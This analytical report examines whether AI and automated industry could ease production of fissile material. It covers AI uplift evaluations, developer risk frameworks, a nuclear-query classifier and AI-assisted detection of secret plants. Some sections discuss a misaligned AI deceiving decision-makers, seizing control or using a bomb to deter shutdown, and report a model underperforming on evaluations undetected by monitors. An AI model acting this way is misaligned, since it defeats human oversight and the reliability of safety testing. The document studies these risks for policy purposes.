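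Population would also matter less. Binder points out that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base if they no longer need workers. That could help small, rich states more than poor ones, because the rich states could buy the first robots and factories.

Automation could also give states a new reason to want fissile material. Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and that the rival's most straightforward response would be to build more weapons. This argument applies first to countries that already have nuclear weapons, but a country without them might also decide to build them if it stopped trusting an ally's protection.

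### What firms would gain

Full automation would give a robotics company more productive capacity, but the company would still be subject to its host state's laws and to inspection. A profitable company also has little use for a nuclear weapon, and its customers, employees and insurers would have reasons to object to secret nuclear work.

Two developments could weaken these limits. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and that permissive governments would attract investment. A firm might then choose a country with weak inspectors. If one firm produced most of that country's wealth, officials might also hesitate to search its buildings. By then the firm would be acting more like a state, and foreign governments would probably treat it as one.

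Existing protection against private groups doesn't cover this case well. VCDNP (2025), a disarmament centre in Vienna, explains that governments have traditionally kept nuclear material away from non-state actors with "guns, gates and guards" at the sites that hold it. Guards can't protect material at a plant nobody knows about. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, include nuclear proliferation and terrorism among the risks that commercial innovation could increase.

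### Would a misaligned AI system bother?

A misaligned system would need land, power, machines, uranium and time to work unobserved. Time may be the hardest to get, because the system would have to control a site for at least months while its owners, the police and inspectors could all intervene.

Self-expanding industry helps less with the fissile material barrier than it first appears to. Binder's growth rates are for a whole economy, with hundreds of industries that supply one another. A warehouse full of robots can't double itself every year without chips, motors and metal from outside, so an AI system with one hidden site would have to keep buying them. To avoid this, it would need to control a large part of the economy, and by then it would have many other sources of power.

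A 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, examined how AI might cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the study's three nuclear scenarios: a government gives AI a role in launch decisions, AI deceives the people who make those decisions, or AI takes control without permission. All three use existing weapons, and none involves making new fissile material. This suggests that the researchers saw more direct routes to nuclear war, although they don't appear to have compared these routes with making new material.

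Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. The team considered engineered pandemics and powerful greenhouse gases more plausible ways to cause extinction. It also concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have that goal, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep running without human maintenance.

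Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system already in control would have no reason to hurry and could force people to do its work. This is a reasonable objection to RAND's conclusion about extinction, but it makes secret enrichment look even less important, because a system with that much control would not need to hide an enrichment plant.

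Even a single bomb, though it could not cause extinction, could help a misaligned AI blackmail people or deter them from shutting it down. But other weapons would probably be easier to obtain. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, which concerns human misuse of AI, ranks biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term dangers and advanced nuclear arms as a long-term one. The rankings rest on Martin's judgement, but they fit the argument in *AI and Cheap Weapons* that expertise is a bigger obstacle for biological and cyber weapons than for nuclear ones. A misaligned AI would have expertise from the start, so it would have little reason to begin with the weapon that needs the most industry.

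### Few owners or many

The danger depends heavily on how many independent owners could make fissile material. If a million small groups had the means and one in 10,000 tried, there would be 100 attempts. At the same rate, 50 owners would produce only a 1 in 200 chance of an attempt. This rate is invented, and governments seek nuclear weapons much more often than that, since nine of the world's roughly 200 states have them. But the example shows why cheap production in a few hands would be a different problem from "easy nukes".

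Fast growth could keep industry concentrated. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Saving more has a similar effect. In Part 1, a country that reinvests everything has, after two years, about twice the output of a rival that started equal but reinvests half. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could eventually outgrow the rest of the world combined. That country could then have the resources to monitor all the others.

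Other pressures would spread the technology. Robots are ordinary manufactured goods, and a small humanoid already sells for about $13,500. Forethought gives the example of solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 as production grew. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that competition would make it hard for countries to hold back. Centrifuges also spread despite decades of effort to contain them.

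Hundreds of millions of people might own robots while a few countries and companies owned the mines, chip plants and machine factories needed to build more. The car industry works this way. Such an arrangement would still let governments control the supply chain for a time, though no one knows how long.

Concentration would also be dangerous, because there might be nobody able to police the few owners. Lawfare contributors consider the claim that the first nuclear-armed country to develop AGI would soon be the only nuclear-armed country and could demand tribute from the rest. They are unsure, partly because nuclear weapons are simple and old-fashioned enough to resist interference. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to prevent such dominance by sabotaging each other's AI projects, while the leading states keep dangerous capabilities away from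 rogue actors. That would preserve a small group of powerful owners, but it could also push them to build larger arsenals.

### Controls on general-purpose robots

Governments could license or register robots, require remote monitoring, or oblige developers to make the robots' AI refuse certain work. But general-purpose robots are useful because they can do almost anything, which makes such controls hard to enforce. A robot that assembles washing machines could also assemble other machinery, and someone watching it might not be able to tell the difference.

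Monitoring becomes harder as the number of robots grows. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AGI. If 50 million robots were in use and a monitoring system wrongly flagged one in 10,000 each year, investigators would face 5,000 false alarms a year. Most of the genuine cases, if there were any, would not involve uranium.

Binder doubts that regulation could stop the technology altogether. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and a ban agreed between the United States and China would still leave every other country free to build or import them. Regulation could also miss home-made machines, since hobbyists have already connected language models to their own robots. If, as Drexler argues, the most productive factories use specialised machinery, rules aimed at humanoids would miss much of the equipment that matters.

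The AI that runs the robots may be easier to control than their bodies. In Part 1, Binder models robots that have no onboard computers and are controlled by AI in a data centre. The data centre's operator could then monitor and refuse jobs, like any other AI provider. Bostrom proposes something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that nobody needed a private synthesis machine. Automated factories could work the same way, selling parts while their machines stayed under supervision. But control through data centres would not stop a state that ran its own, and it would be less effective against everyone else once a capable AI could run on a computer inside the robot.

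Narrower controls would be easier to enforce because inspectors would have fewer things to watch, and they would burden the rest of industry less. Governments already restrict exports of certain metal printers, and they can tighten rules on specialised enrichment equipment and uranium without regulating what household robots may do. Such rules would not stop a state that could make all the equipment itself.

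## Tests of whether today's AI models help

Fully automated factories are still a forecast, but AI models that answer technical questions are already widely used. Their developers and the US government have tested whether those answers could help somebody make a nuclear weapon. The tests aim to estimate uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person or group could already do with other tools. The published results are mostly reassuring but narrow, and the testers with the best information have kept their findings secret.

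### OpenAI's test of o1

In December 2024 OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, for its model o1. OpenAI recruited nine specialists in nuclear and radiological threats, taught them its risk scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical, and quizzed them on it. The specialists then held free-form conversations with a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and judged how much each conversation could help with making a weapon.

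Of the 42 conversations, 32 ended with a Low rating and 10 with a Medium one. Four were first rated High, but other experts reviewed and lowered those ratings. The version with safeguards refused every Medium and High request. OpenAI concluded that this version could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It added that it could not assess some steps because it had used no classified information, and that a full evaluation would need the US Department of Energy.

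The review process favoured low ratings. Only conversations rated High or above went to other experts, so a second opinion could lower a High rating but could not raise a Low or Medium one. The sample was also small. Even if the 42 conversations had been independent and typical, finding none that deserved a High rating would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of such conversations of up to about 7%, and a weapons programme could hold thousands of conversations.

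OpenAI's test also didn't measure uplift directly, which would have required comparing people who used o1 with similar people who had only textbooks and a search engine. Experts can tell whether an answer is right, but they are poor stand-ins for a novice who doesn't know what to ask, or for an engineer in a struggling government programme who needs one fault explained.

OpenAI also gave o1 two multiple-choice tests. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering with a focus on nonproliferation, and OpenAI found that o1 did 20% better on it than GPT-4o, an earlier model. The second had 87 questions meant to require expert and tacit knowledge. Developers can easily repeat such tests with every new model, which makes them useful for spotting a trend. But they are a weak measure of tacit knowledge, because a model can pick the right written answer without having the skill.

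### Secret tests by the US government

Government specialists can use the classified information that OpenAI lacked. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA staff were "red teaming" the models, or trying to get dangerous help from them, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret setting, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading model in one before. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

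Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has objected that such tests show little about a model that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets. The model may fail to help because it lacks the information, so its failure doesn't show that the testers asked the right questions.

This objection seems right about weapon design, where much of the important knowledge is still classified. It applies less to producing fissile material. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges with modest resources, and much of what held others back was ordinary engineering and management problems. A model could help with those even if its training data included no classified information. An NNSA specialist would be well placed to notice such help if the testers looked for it, but whether they did is not public.

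*Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported on 27 February that the administration had told every US agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute was about military use of Claude, not the nuclear tests. A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

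In June, Anthropic and the US government were cooperating on some tests while tensions between them grew. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) described recent joint work on finding security flaws, but also a new directive that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models. It also reported an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency was taking a key role in this programme, though the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

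Outsiders still can't tell what the government tests for. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described complaints that agencies had revealed very little about how they test leading models. Keeping nuclear results secret makes sense, because a list of what a model got right would be useful to a weapons programme. But it means that most of the public evidence on nuclear uplift comes from tests by people who lacked the relevant secrets.

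### Anthropic's classifier

The NNSA work produced one public result. After a year of red teaming, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test the classifier, the company wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA confirmed which ones it should flag.

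The classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If every error was a missed weapons query, then

0.052 × s = 0.038

where s is the share of prompts that were about weapons. That gives s = 73%. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were a little over 300 prompts, so about 220 concerned weapons and only about 80 were harmless. A perfect score on 80 prompts is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to nearly 4%.

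That margin matters because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 conversations in a million are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic's classifier did wrongly flag people discussing current affairs when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

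Anthropic also saw the classifier work on realistic misuse while using it on only some of Claude's traffic. Some of the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running, sent deliberately worrying prompts, and it flagged them.

Requests for help with a weapon are easy to recognise as nuclear, but much of a programme to produce fissile material would look like ordinary engineering or office work. The 94.8% figure applies to queries that a nuclear specialist would label as being about weapons, so it doesn't measure the chance of catching a programme. The classifier also can't monitor a model that a government runs for itself.

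### How developers rank the risk

Leading developers publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) divides dangers into two groups. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement are "tracked categories", which OpenAI measures with each major release and has to prepare safeguards for. Nuclear and radiological weapons are a "research category", which means they could also cause severe harm but OpenAI is still working out how to assess them.

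A danger has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it. The assessments in the last column are not OpenAI's.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does help with fissile material meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path by which AI could lead to severe harm | Probably, at least for a struggling state |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the danger | Doubtful without classified information |
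| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes, if someone used the bomb on a city |
| Net new | Something the same actor could not have done, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Not for a capable state, perhaps for a weak one |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can put right | Yes for the bomb, though making the material takes months or years |

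OpenAI says that research categories either need more work before they can be measured rigorously or cause no direct harm themselves but could weaken other safeguards. Nuclear weapons evidently fall in the first group. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the change, describes tracked categories as areas where OpenAI already had mature tests. The framework's nuclear entry also mentions the complications of handling classified information.

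So the lower ranking doesn't mean that OpenAI considers a nuclear bomb less serious than a chemical weapon, but it does affect when safeguards are required. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High level in a tracked category, and even during development if the model reaches the Critical level. The nuclear category has no levels. OpenAI says it would strengthen safeguards and consider further steps in consultation with the US government if a model turned out to be dangerous, but nothing in the category obliges it to hold the model back.

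The definition is also limited to models that could enable or greatly speed up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". It might not cover a model that helped a government that enriched uranium openly, with inspectors present, and put off deciding whether to build a bomb.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In February 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month under a new version of the company's safety policy, concentrates on known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research, but not on nuclear weapons.

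The company says it gives priority to dangers that are both highly likely and highly damaging, and where AI clearly adds something that other technologies don't. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. It gives extra weight to dangers that come with little warning.

Nuclear weapons score low on several of these criteria, largely because of the material barrier. No private group has ever made fissile material, so there is no history of such attacks, and production has usually been slow and conspicuous enough to give some warning. The criteria are a reasonable way for a company with limited staff to set priorities today, but they make the ranking depend on the barrier staying in place. If AI and automated industry began to weaken the barrier, nuclear risk would deserve a higher rank,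 and a developer that had stopped checking for it might be late to notice.

Both companies' frameworks also focus on private actors. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons concerns novices with basic technical training, and Anthropic's framework refers to individuals, small groups and moderately resourced teams. That focus makes sense for biology, but the most likely beneficiary of AI advice on fissile material is a government that has land, money and uranium and manages its engineers badly. Neither company has set a threshold for such a user.

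### The system cards of September 2026

In September 2026 both companies published system cards for much stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, has sections on chemical and biological weapons, AI research and cyberattacks, but its table of contents has no heading for nuclear weapons. The opening safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't discuss nuclear weapons either, and the fixed set of hostile prompts OpenAI used to test the model's refusals covers biology, violence and cyberattacks.

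Government specialists may have secretly tested whether these models could help a nuclear programme. But there is less public evidence now than in 2024 for judging whether the models of 2026 could help more than o1 could.

Results in other fields are a reason to want that evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Less than seventeen months later, it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level on its scale. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it doesn't think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It would be a mistake to assume that the negative result for o1 also applies to models released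 two years later.

Negative results may also become harder to trust. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in some evaluations and found that it could do so without its monitors detecting it. The company's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions unprompted. Still, a low score on a future nuclear evaluation would be weaker evidence if the model could underperform undetected.

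### What the experts think

Where tests are missing, the main alternative is to ask experts. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, held workshops with the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP. The Forum's summary, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), mainly argues that a lack of dangerous knowledge does less to stop malicious actors than the difficulty of getting hold of suitable nuclear material, which it calls the "principal bottleneck". The Forum therefore suggests that strengthening the security of nuclear sites may be better than concentrating on what AI models can do.

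The workshops dealt with theft from civilian sites and with sabotage, not with whether AI can help produce fissile material. The organisers chose those subjects partly because experts had warned that it would be hard to make progress on weapons development without classified information. When the participants called material the bottleneck, they had in mind an attacker who needs to get at existing stocks. Their judgement confirms how important the material barrier is, but it is not evidence of how much AI could weaken it.

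A longer report by Sarah Case Lackner and Zaheed Kara came out of the same discussions. According to VCDNP's summary, it concludes that responsibility for reducing these risks should be shared but will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. The Forum supported the work, and the AI companies behind it have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The conclusion could still be right, because guards, alarms and accounting protect a store of uranium whichever model a thief has used, while restricting one company's model leaves the others available.

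A second group of experts was more worried about the production of weapons material. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology in a 2025 study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Several were seriously concerned that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make this material easier to obtain, especially through secret enrichment. They thought AI might make specialist and tacit knowledge more accessible, help to plan research and rule out dead ends, or find new methods of enrichment. They also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons programme.

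Production came up in the interviews even though none of the study's six main questions, which covered the use of nuclear weapons, military policy and where to invest, asked about enrichment. However, Shaw and colleagues don't count how many people held each view, and they set aside the question of how far AI would help actors with little capability of their own. The interviews show that informed people consider the danger worth raising, but they don't provide a probability, and no one in the study claimed to have tested the idea.

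The two groups don't really contradict each other. For terrorists in the next few years, stealing fissile material is more realistic than enriching uranium, so good security at existing sites is the natural answer. Over a longer period, or for a government, production matters more, and that is where Shaw and colleagues' interviewees thought AI and manufacturing would together make a difference.

### Better science does not mean a quicker programme

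General scientific ability has meanwhile kept rising. In April 2025 OpenAI expected that AI systems would soon be able to do new science. In its September 2026 card Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were better than the previous models at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning. Some of their largest gains were in scientific and engineering work through a computer terminal. On coding tasks, they matched or beat the previous Fable model at roughly half the cost.

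Better reasoning is relevant to Khlaaf's objection because a model that has never seen a secret may still be able to work it out if it follows from known physics. Developers therefore can't assume that keeping sensitive documents out of the training data will stop a model from producing the information in them.

But many of the problems in a first enrichment plant are different. An engineer may know only that a machine has failed, not which measurement to take next. Difficult physics did not hold back past programmes such as Libya's either. Progress in scientific reasoning is therefore weak evidence that fissile material is becoming cheap, although it is good evidence that expert advice is improving.

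### Advice is not the same as running a programme

In nearly all nuclear-related tests of AI models so far, a person asks questions and the model answers them. A weapons programme could also use AI to manage the project or do the physical work, but any tests of those uses have been in related fields.

| Kind of help | Closest tests so far | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | OpenAI's 42 conversations and two quizzes, the NNSA's secret tests, general science benchmarks | Whether a real team would get a working machine any sooner |
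| Management | Long software and office tasks, assessments of automated AI research | Whether a model can run a project with staff, suppliers and hardware for several years |
| Physical work | General tests of robots, none of them nuclear | Whether machines could build, run and repair a plant |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for biology if someone can connect it to equipment and it then completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The nuclear category has no equivalent. OpenAI also has a research category called long-range autonomy, for models that carry out a long series of actions without human direction. But a model falls into this category only if those actions would be enough to bring about a danger at the High level, and the framework has no High level for nuclear weapons. Read literally, this definition would exclude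 a model that managed an entire enrichment programme.

Anthropic's work on automated research is more relevant to the management question. In its September card, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers. In an amended securities filing in November, it said it had nevertheless met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. These assessments are mainly about AI research, where most experiments run on computers. An enrichment programme also depends on slow physical work, so a model that doubled the speed of software research might shorten the programme by far less than half.

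Most of these tests also rest on the assumption that the danger comes from the user. A misaligned AI system seeking fissile material would already have whatever expertise the model has, and a filter on users' questions might not detect anything unusual. OpenAI has a research category for models that survive, copy themselves and acquire resources without permission, which is more relevant to this case than any test of nuclear knowledge.

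Developers could learn more by asking several teams of engineers to develop a harmless, unrelated machine of comparable difficulty, giving AI to half of the teams, and recording how many people, months and dollars each needed before its machine ran reliably. No one would need classified information, and the results would reflect AI's help with management as well as its advice. But the test would be expensive. Ten teams of six working for a year would take 60 person-years, and ten results would still leave a wide margin of error. Records from ordinary industry would be a cheaper guide. If AI helped manufacturers bring complicated new machines into service much faster and with fewer engineers, a weapons programme could probably expect some of the same benefit.

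## How well AI finds hidden nuclear activity

AI could help the people who look for secret nuclear plants as well as the people who build them. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and private analysts collect far more pictures, trade records and text than they can study, and software can sort this material quickly. But a detection system can miss a real plant or flag an innocent site, and published trials measure time saved much more often than either kind of error.

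### One plant among 100,000 sites

False alarms matter because secret plants are rare. Suppose a region has 100,000 industrial sites, one of which is a secret enrichment plant, and a detector is right 99% of the time about both secret plants and ordinary sites. It will almost certainly flag the plant, but it will also flag 1% of the ordinary sites, or about 1,000. Each flagged site therefore has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the plant.

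If an analyst needed a week to clear each site, the list would take 20 analysts about a year. Visiting the sites would be harder. The IAEA says it has around 870 safeguards staff, including about 275 inspectors, and they already have to check the world's declared plants.

A second source of evidence shortens the list dramatically if its errors are independent of the first source's errors. Each new clue changes the odds like this:

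odds after = odds before × (chance of the clue at a secret plant ÷ chance of the clue at an ordinary site)

In the example, the fraction is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, so each source that flags a site multiplies the odds by 99.

| Sources that must all flag the site | Chance of catching the plant | False alarms | Chance that a flagged site is the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 98% | 10 | 9% |
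| Three | 97% | 0.1 | 91% |

Real sources are less accurate and less independent than this. If three independent sources each detected a secret plant only 80% of the time, all three would detect it only 51% of the time, so analysts do better to weigh the evidence together than to require a detection from every source. Sources can also share errors. An ordinary factory that looks suspicious in a photograph may look suspicious in a thermal image for the same reason. If the second source repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 500 would remain instead of 10.

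### Video from declared plants

AI has made the most progress at declared plants, where it reviews video from the inspectors' own cameras. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has built a tool for Euratom, which inspects nuclear sites in the European Union. According to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cuts the number of events inspectors need to review closely from 700 in six months to 11. Inspectors are now introducing it across the EU.

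The Joint Research Centre also claims that the tool still spots everything that matters, but gives no miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1% of relevant events, testers would need to run it on about 300 such events without a miss. At 11 events every six months, that would take almost 14 years, although testers could shorten this by pooling results from many plants or staging events for the cameras. They would need to stage diversions anyway to test whether the tool detects them, since real ones are so rare.

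Other groups are working on the same task. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train these systems interactively, which could suit inspectors, whose security rules limit the data they can use. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from an American national laboratory, applies general-purpose models that handle pictures and text, because the IAEA's surveillance data is growing faster than its staff can comfortably review it.

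The IAEA already uses AI to analyse data and review footage, according to its *Emerging Technologies Workshop*. Its experts listed accuracy and false alarms as difficulties for both video review and the checking of used reactor fuel in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021). For used fuel, AI sometimes matched traditional instruments but was not accurate enough to work on its own.

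None of these tools can find a plant where inspectors have no cameras. The best-known official figure for detection, a probability of about 90%, is an IAEA target for noticing the diversion of a significant amount of material, not a measured success rate for finding secret plants. Allison and Herzog nevertheless use it to set the accuracy of detection in their formal model, including for undeclared enrichment. They also count four clear secret efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Nobody can turn that count into a detection rate without knowing how many remain hidden.

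### Satellite images

Satellites can look at a site without its owner's permission, so they matter most for undeclared plants. But most published work starts from a site that analysts already know about.

One trial concerns Natanz in Iran, where the government announced in 2020 that it would build an underground hall for assembling centrifuges. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) applies an automated method to public satellite images of the ground above it, taken between December 2019 and July 2024, to work out when and where construction took place. It uses these coarser images because sharp commercial ones were infrequent. Clouds spoiled some images, the landscape changed with the seasons, and the relevant changes affected only a few of the roughly 24,000 pixels. A method that can date construction at Natanz would be useful for monitoring,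 but finding an unknown site somewhere in Iran is a much bigger task.

Heat is another clue to nuclear activity. Researchers have tested thermal imaging on Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, because inspectors cannot go there. Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, studied 29 public thermal images of the site and warned against using such images alone to decide whether a plant is running. *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery* (Ha, Jeong and Koh, 2024) also examined the method's limits. Daily NK's *North Korea expands nuclear capabilities*, by contrast, cited high heat readings as evidence that the enrichment plant and the plutonium laboratory were operating. They may well have been, but the readings show only that something inside the buildings was using energy.

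Analysts look for clues that support each other. In March 2025, 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) combined observations of melting snow at the enrichment plant, smoke from the heating plant that serves the plutonium laboratory, and water flowing from two reactors. Together, these made a good case that work was continuing across the site. Human analysts who knew what each building was for put that case together.

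AI would have to detect nuclear activity in buildings whose purpose outsiders don't know. Allison and Herzog report early promise in combining thermal images with AI, but say that fully automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise their nuclear work. AI also has few examples to learn from, because only a handful of secret enrichment plants are known, and the next one may not look like them. By contrast, the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and has a vast number of earthquakes to learn from.

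### Trade records

A programme that buys equipment abroad leaves traces in shipping and customs data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, an American research group, spent two years testing whether machine learning could find these traces in public records. C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021) describes the pilot. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Machine learning can help expose illicit nuclear trade, says new report*, the pilot covered millions of transactions, and automating data preparation could save analysts hundreds of hours and help them identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work did.

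The time saved is a clear benefit. The value of the longer list is harder to judge, because "potentially high-risk" means only that somebody should look closer. Without knowing how many of the names belonged to real smugglers, an outsider can't tell whether the pilot doubled the true hits or mostly added false alarms.

Purchases can be misleading evidence of a nuclear programme. Montgomery contrasts two orders for aluminium tubes. North Korea's turned out to be a good sign of a centrifuge programme, while Iraq's tubes were for rockets. The Iraqi order became part of the American case for the 2003 invasion, so a false alarm can do far more harm than wasting an analyst's time.

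### The Savannah River trial

In May 2018 the US government announced a plan to make plutonium cores for warheads, known as pits, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. *Machine Learning Using Open Data Sources for Detection of Nuclear Proliferation Activities* (Danielson, Pike and colleagues, 2021), a study from Savannah River National Laboratory, tested whether software could have predicted this plan from earlier public text. Montgomery cites the study as an example of machine learning on news articles that failed to spot known proliferation risks, but the study describes a different test with a more mixed result.

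The team used nuclear search terms to pick out 2.9 million tweets from a 10% sample of those posted from August 2014 to April 2018. They then trained a model that represents each word as a list of numbers, with words used in similar contexts close together. By March 2016, "Savannah River Site" was the closest term to "pit production", more than two years before the announcement. The link still appeared by October 2016 when the team removed tweets it had selected only for naming a particular place or organisation. But when the model used only the most recent one or two years of tweets, it never ranked the site first. The part of the system meant to find unusual patterns in news articles was still unfinished.

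In a follow-up, *Machine Learning Modeling Pipeline for Extracting Nuclear Proliferation Events of Interest*, Danielson, Mayer and colleagues (2022) also searched 12 million news articles and detected the project only one month before the announcement. Their experts judged that more than half of the events the software extracted were relevant, about a quarter unclear and about a quarter noise. The researchers did not measure what share of all relevant events the software found, because there was too much text to check.

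The Twitter result is less impressive than it sounds. Danielson and colleagues explain that the model linked Savannah River to pit production because it had learned that the site processes nuclear material, which was public knowledge. Both terms were also on the team's original search list. More specific evidence appeared in December 2017, when people began tweeting about a leaked government document that outlined the plan, so one of the best clues came from a human source. The team did not report how many other sites the method would have linked to projects that never happened. An analyst would need that number to trust the method's next warning.

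The software also returned so much unrelated news that useful signals were hard to find. For the six months from October 2017, it picked out about 22,400 tweets as similar to its key terms, many of them about political investigations in Washington. Removing every tweet that contained the phrase "national security" cut the list to about 3,700.

The United States also discusses its weapons plants publicly, in newspapers, job advertisements and congressional hearings. A secret programme would leave much less text, in more languages, and some of it would be false. The trial shows that software can usefully organise information from a public debate, but it provides little evidence about whether software could find a plant that nobody is discussing.

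### What analysts made of Kangson

In 2018, *The Diplomat* publicly identified Kangson, an industrial site near Pyongyang, as a suspected secret enrichment plant. Montgomery calls the discovery "probable" and attributes it to the heat the site gave off. Analysts also pointed to the site's size, its perimeter wall and the housing beside it, and American intelligence reportedly already suspected it.

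Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, disagreed in 2020. He argued that Kangson lacked features he would expect at an enrichment plant and looked more like a workshop for making centrifuge parts. Such a workshop would also be large, guarded and warm, so most of the clues fit either kind of site.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between an enrichment plant and a workshop. A wall is 90% likely at the first and 80% likely at the second. Heat in winter is 80% and 40% likely, and the lack of some expected feature is 30% and 90% likely. The odds become

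1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) × (0.3 ÷ 0.9) = 0.75

which is a 43% chance of an enrichment plant. The wall hardly matters, because both kinds of site would have one, and the missing feature more than cancels out the heat. Two careful analysts who disagreed a little about these percentages could easily reach opposite conclusions.

The case for enrichment became much stronger in September 2024, when Kim Jong Un visited a uranium enrichment plant that North Korea had never shown before and state media published photographs. Outside analysts matched the photographs to Kangson, and the IAEA now refers to it as an undeclared enrichment plant. Inspectors have been out of North Korea since 2009, so none has confirmed this on site. For six years, the public argument had rested on satellite images and hints from intelligence, and North Korea's own photographs settled most of it. AI might have found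 Kangson sooner by searching for warm, walled buildings, but it would also have flagged many workshops and ordinary factories.

### Detection in an automated economy

If industry doubled five times, as in the fast-growth scenarios, and the number of sites grew at the same rate, the 100,000 sites in the earlier example would become 3.2 million. The same detector would then raise about 32,000 false alarms for its one true hit. To keep false alarms at 1,000, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03%.

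Ordinary factories might also come to look more like secret ones. A large building with a steady power supply, little traffic and hardly any staff stands out today, but automation could make such buildings normal. Data centres already pose a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites may struggle to distinguish them from other industrial buildings, although their cooling equipment may make them recognisable. Automation would also leave fewer workers who might report a secret plant.

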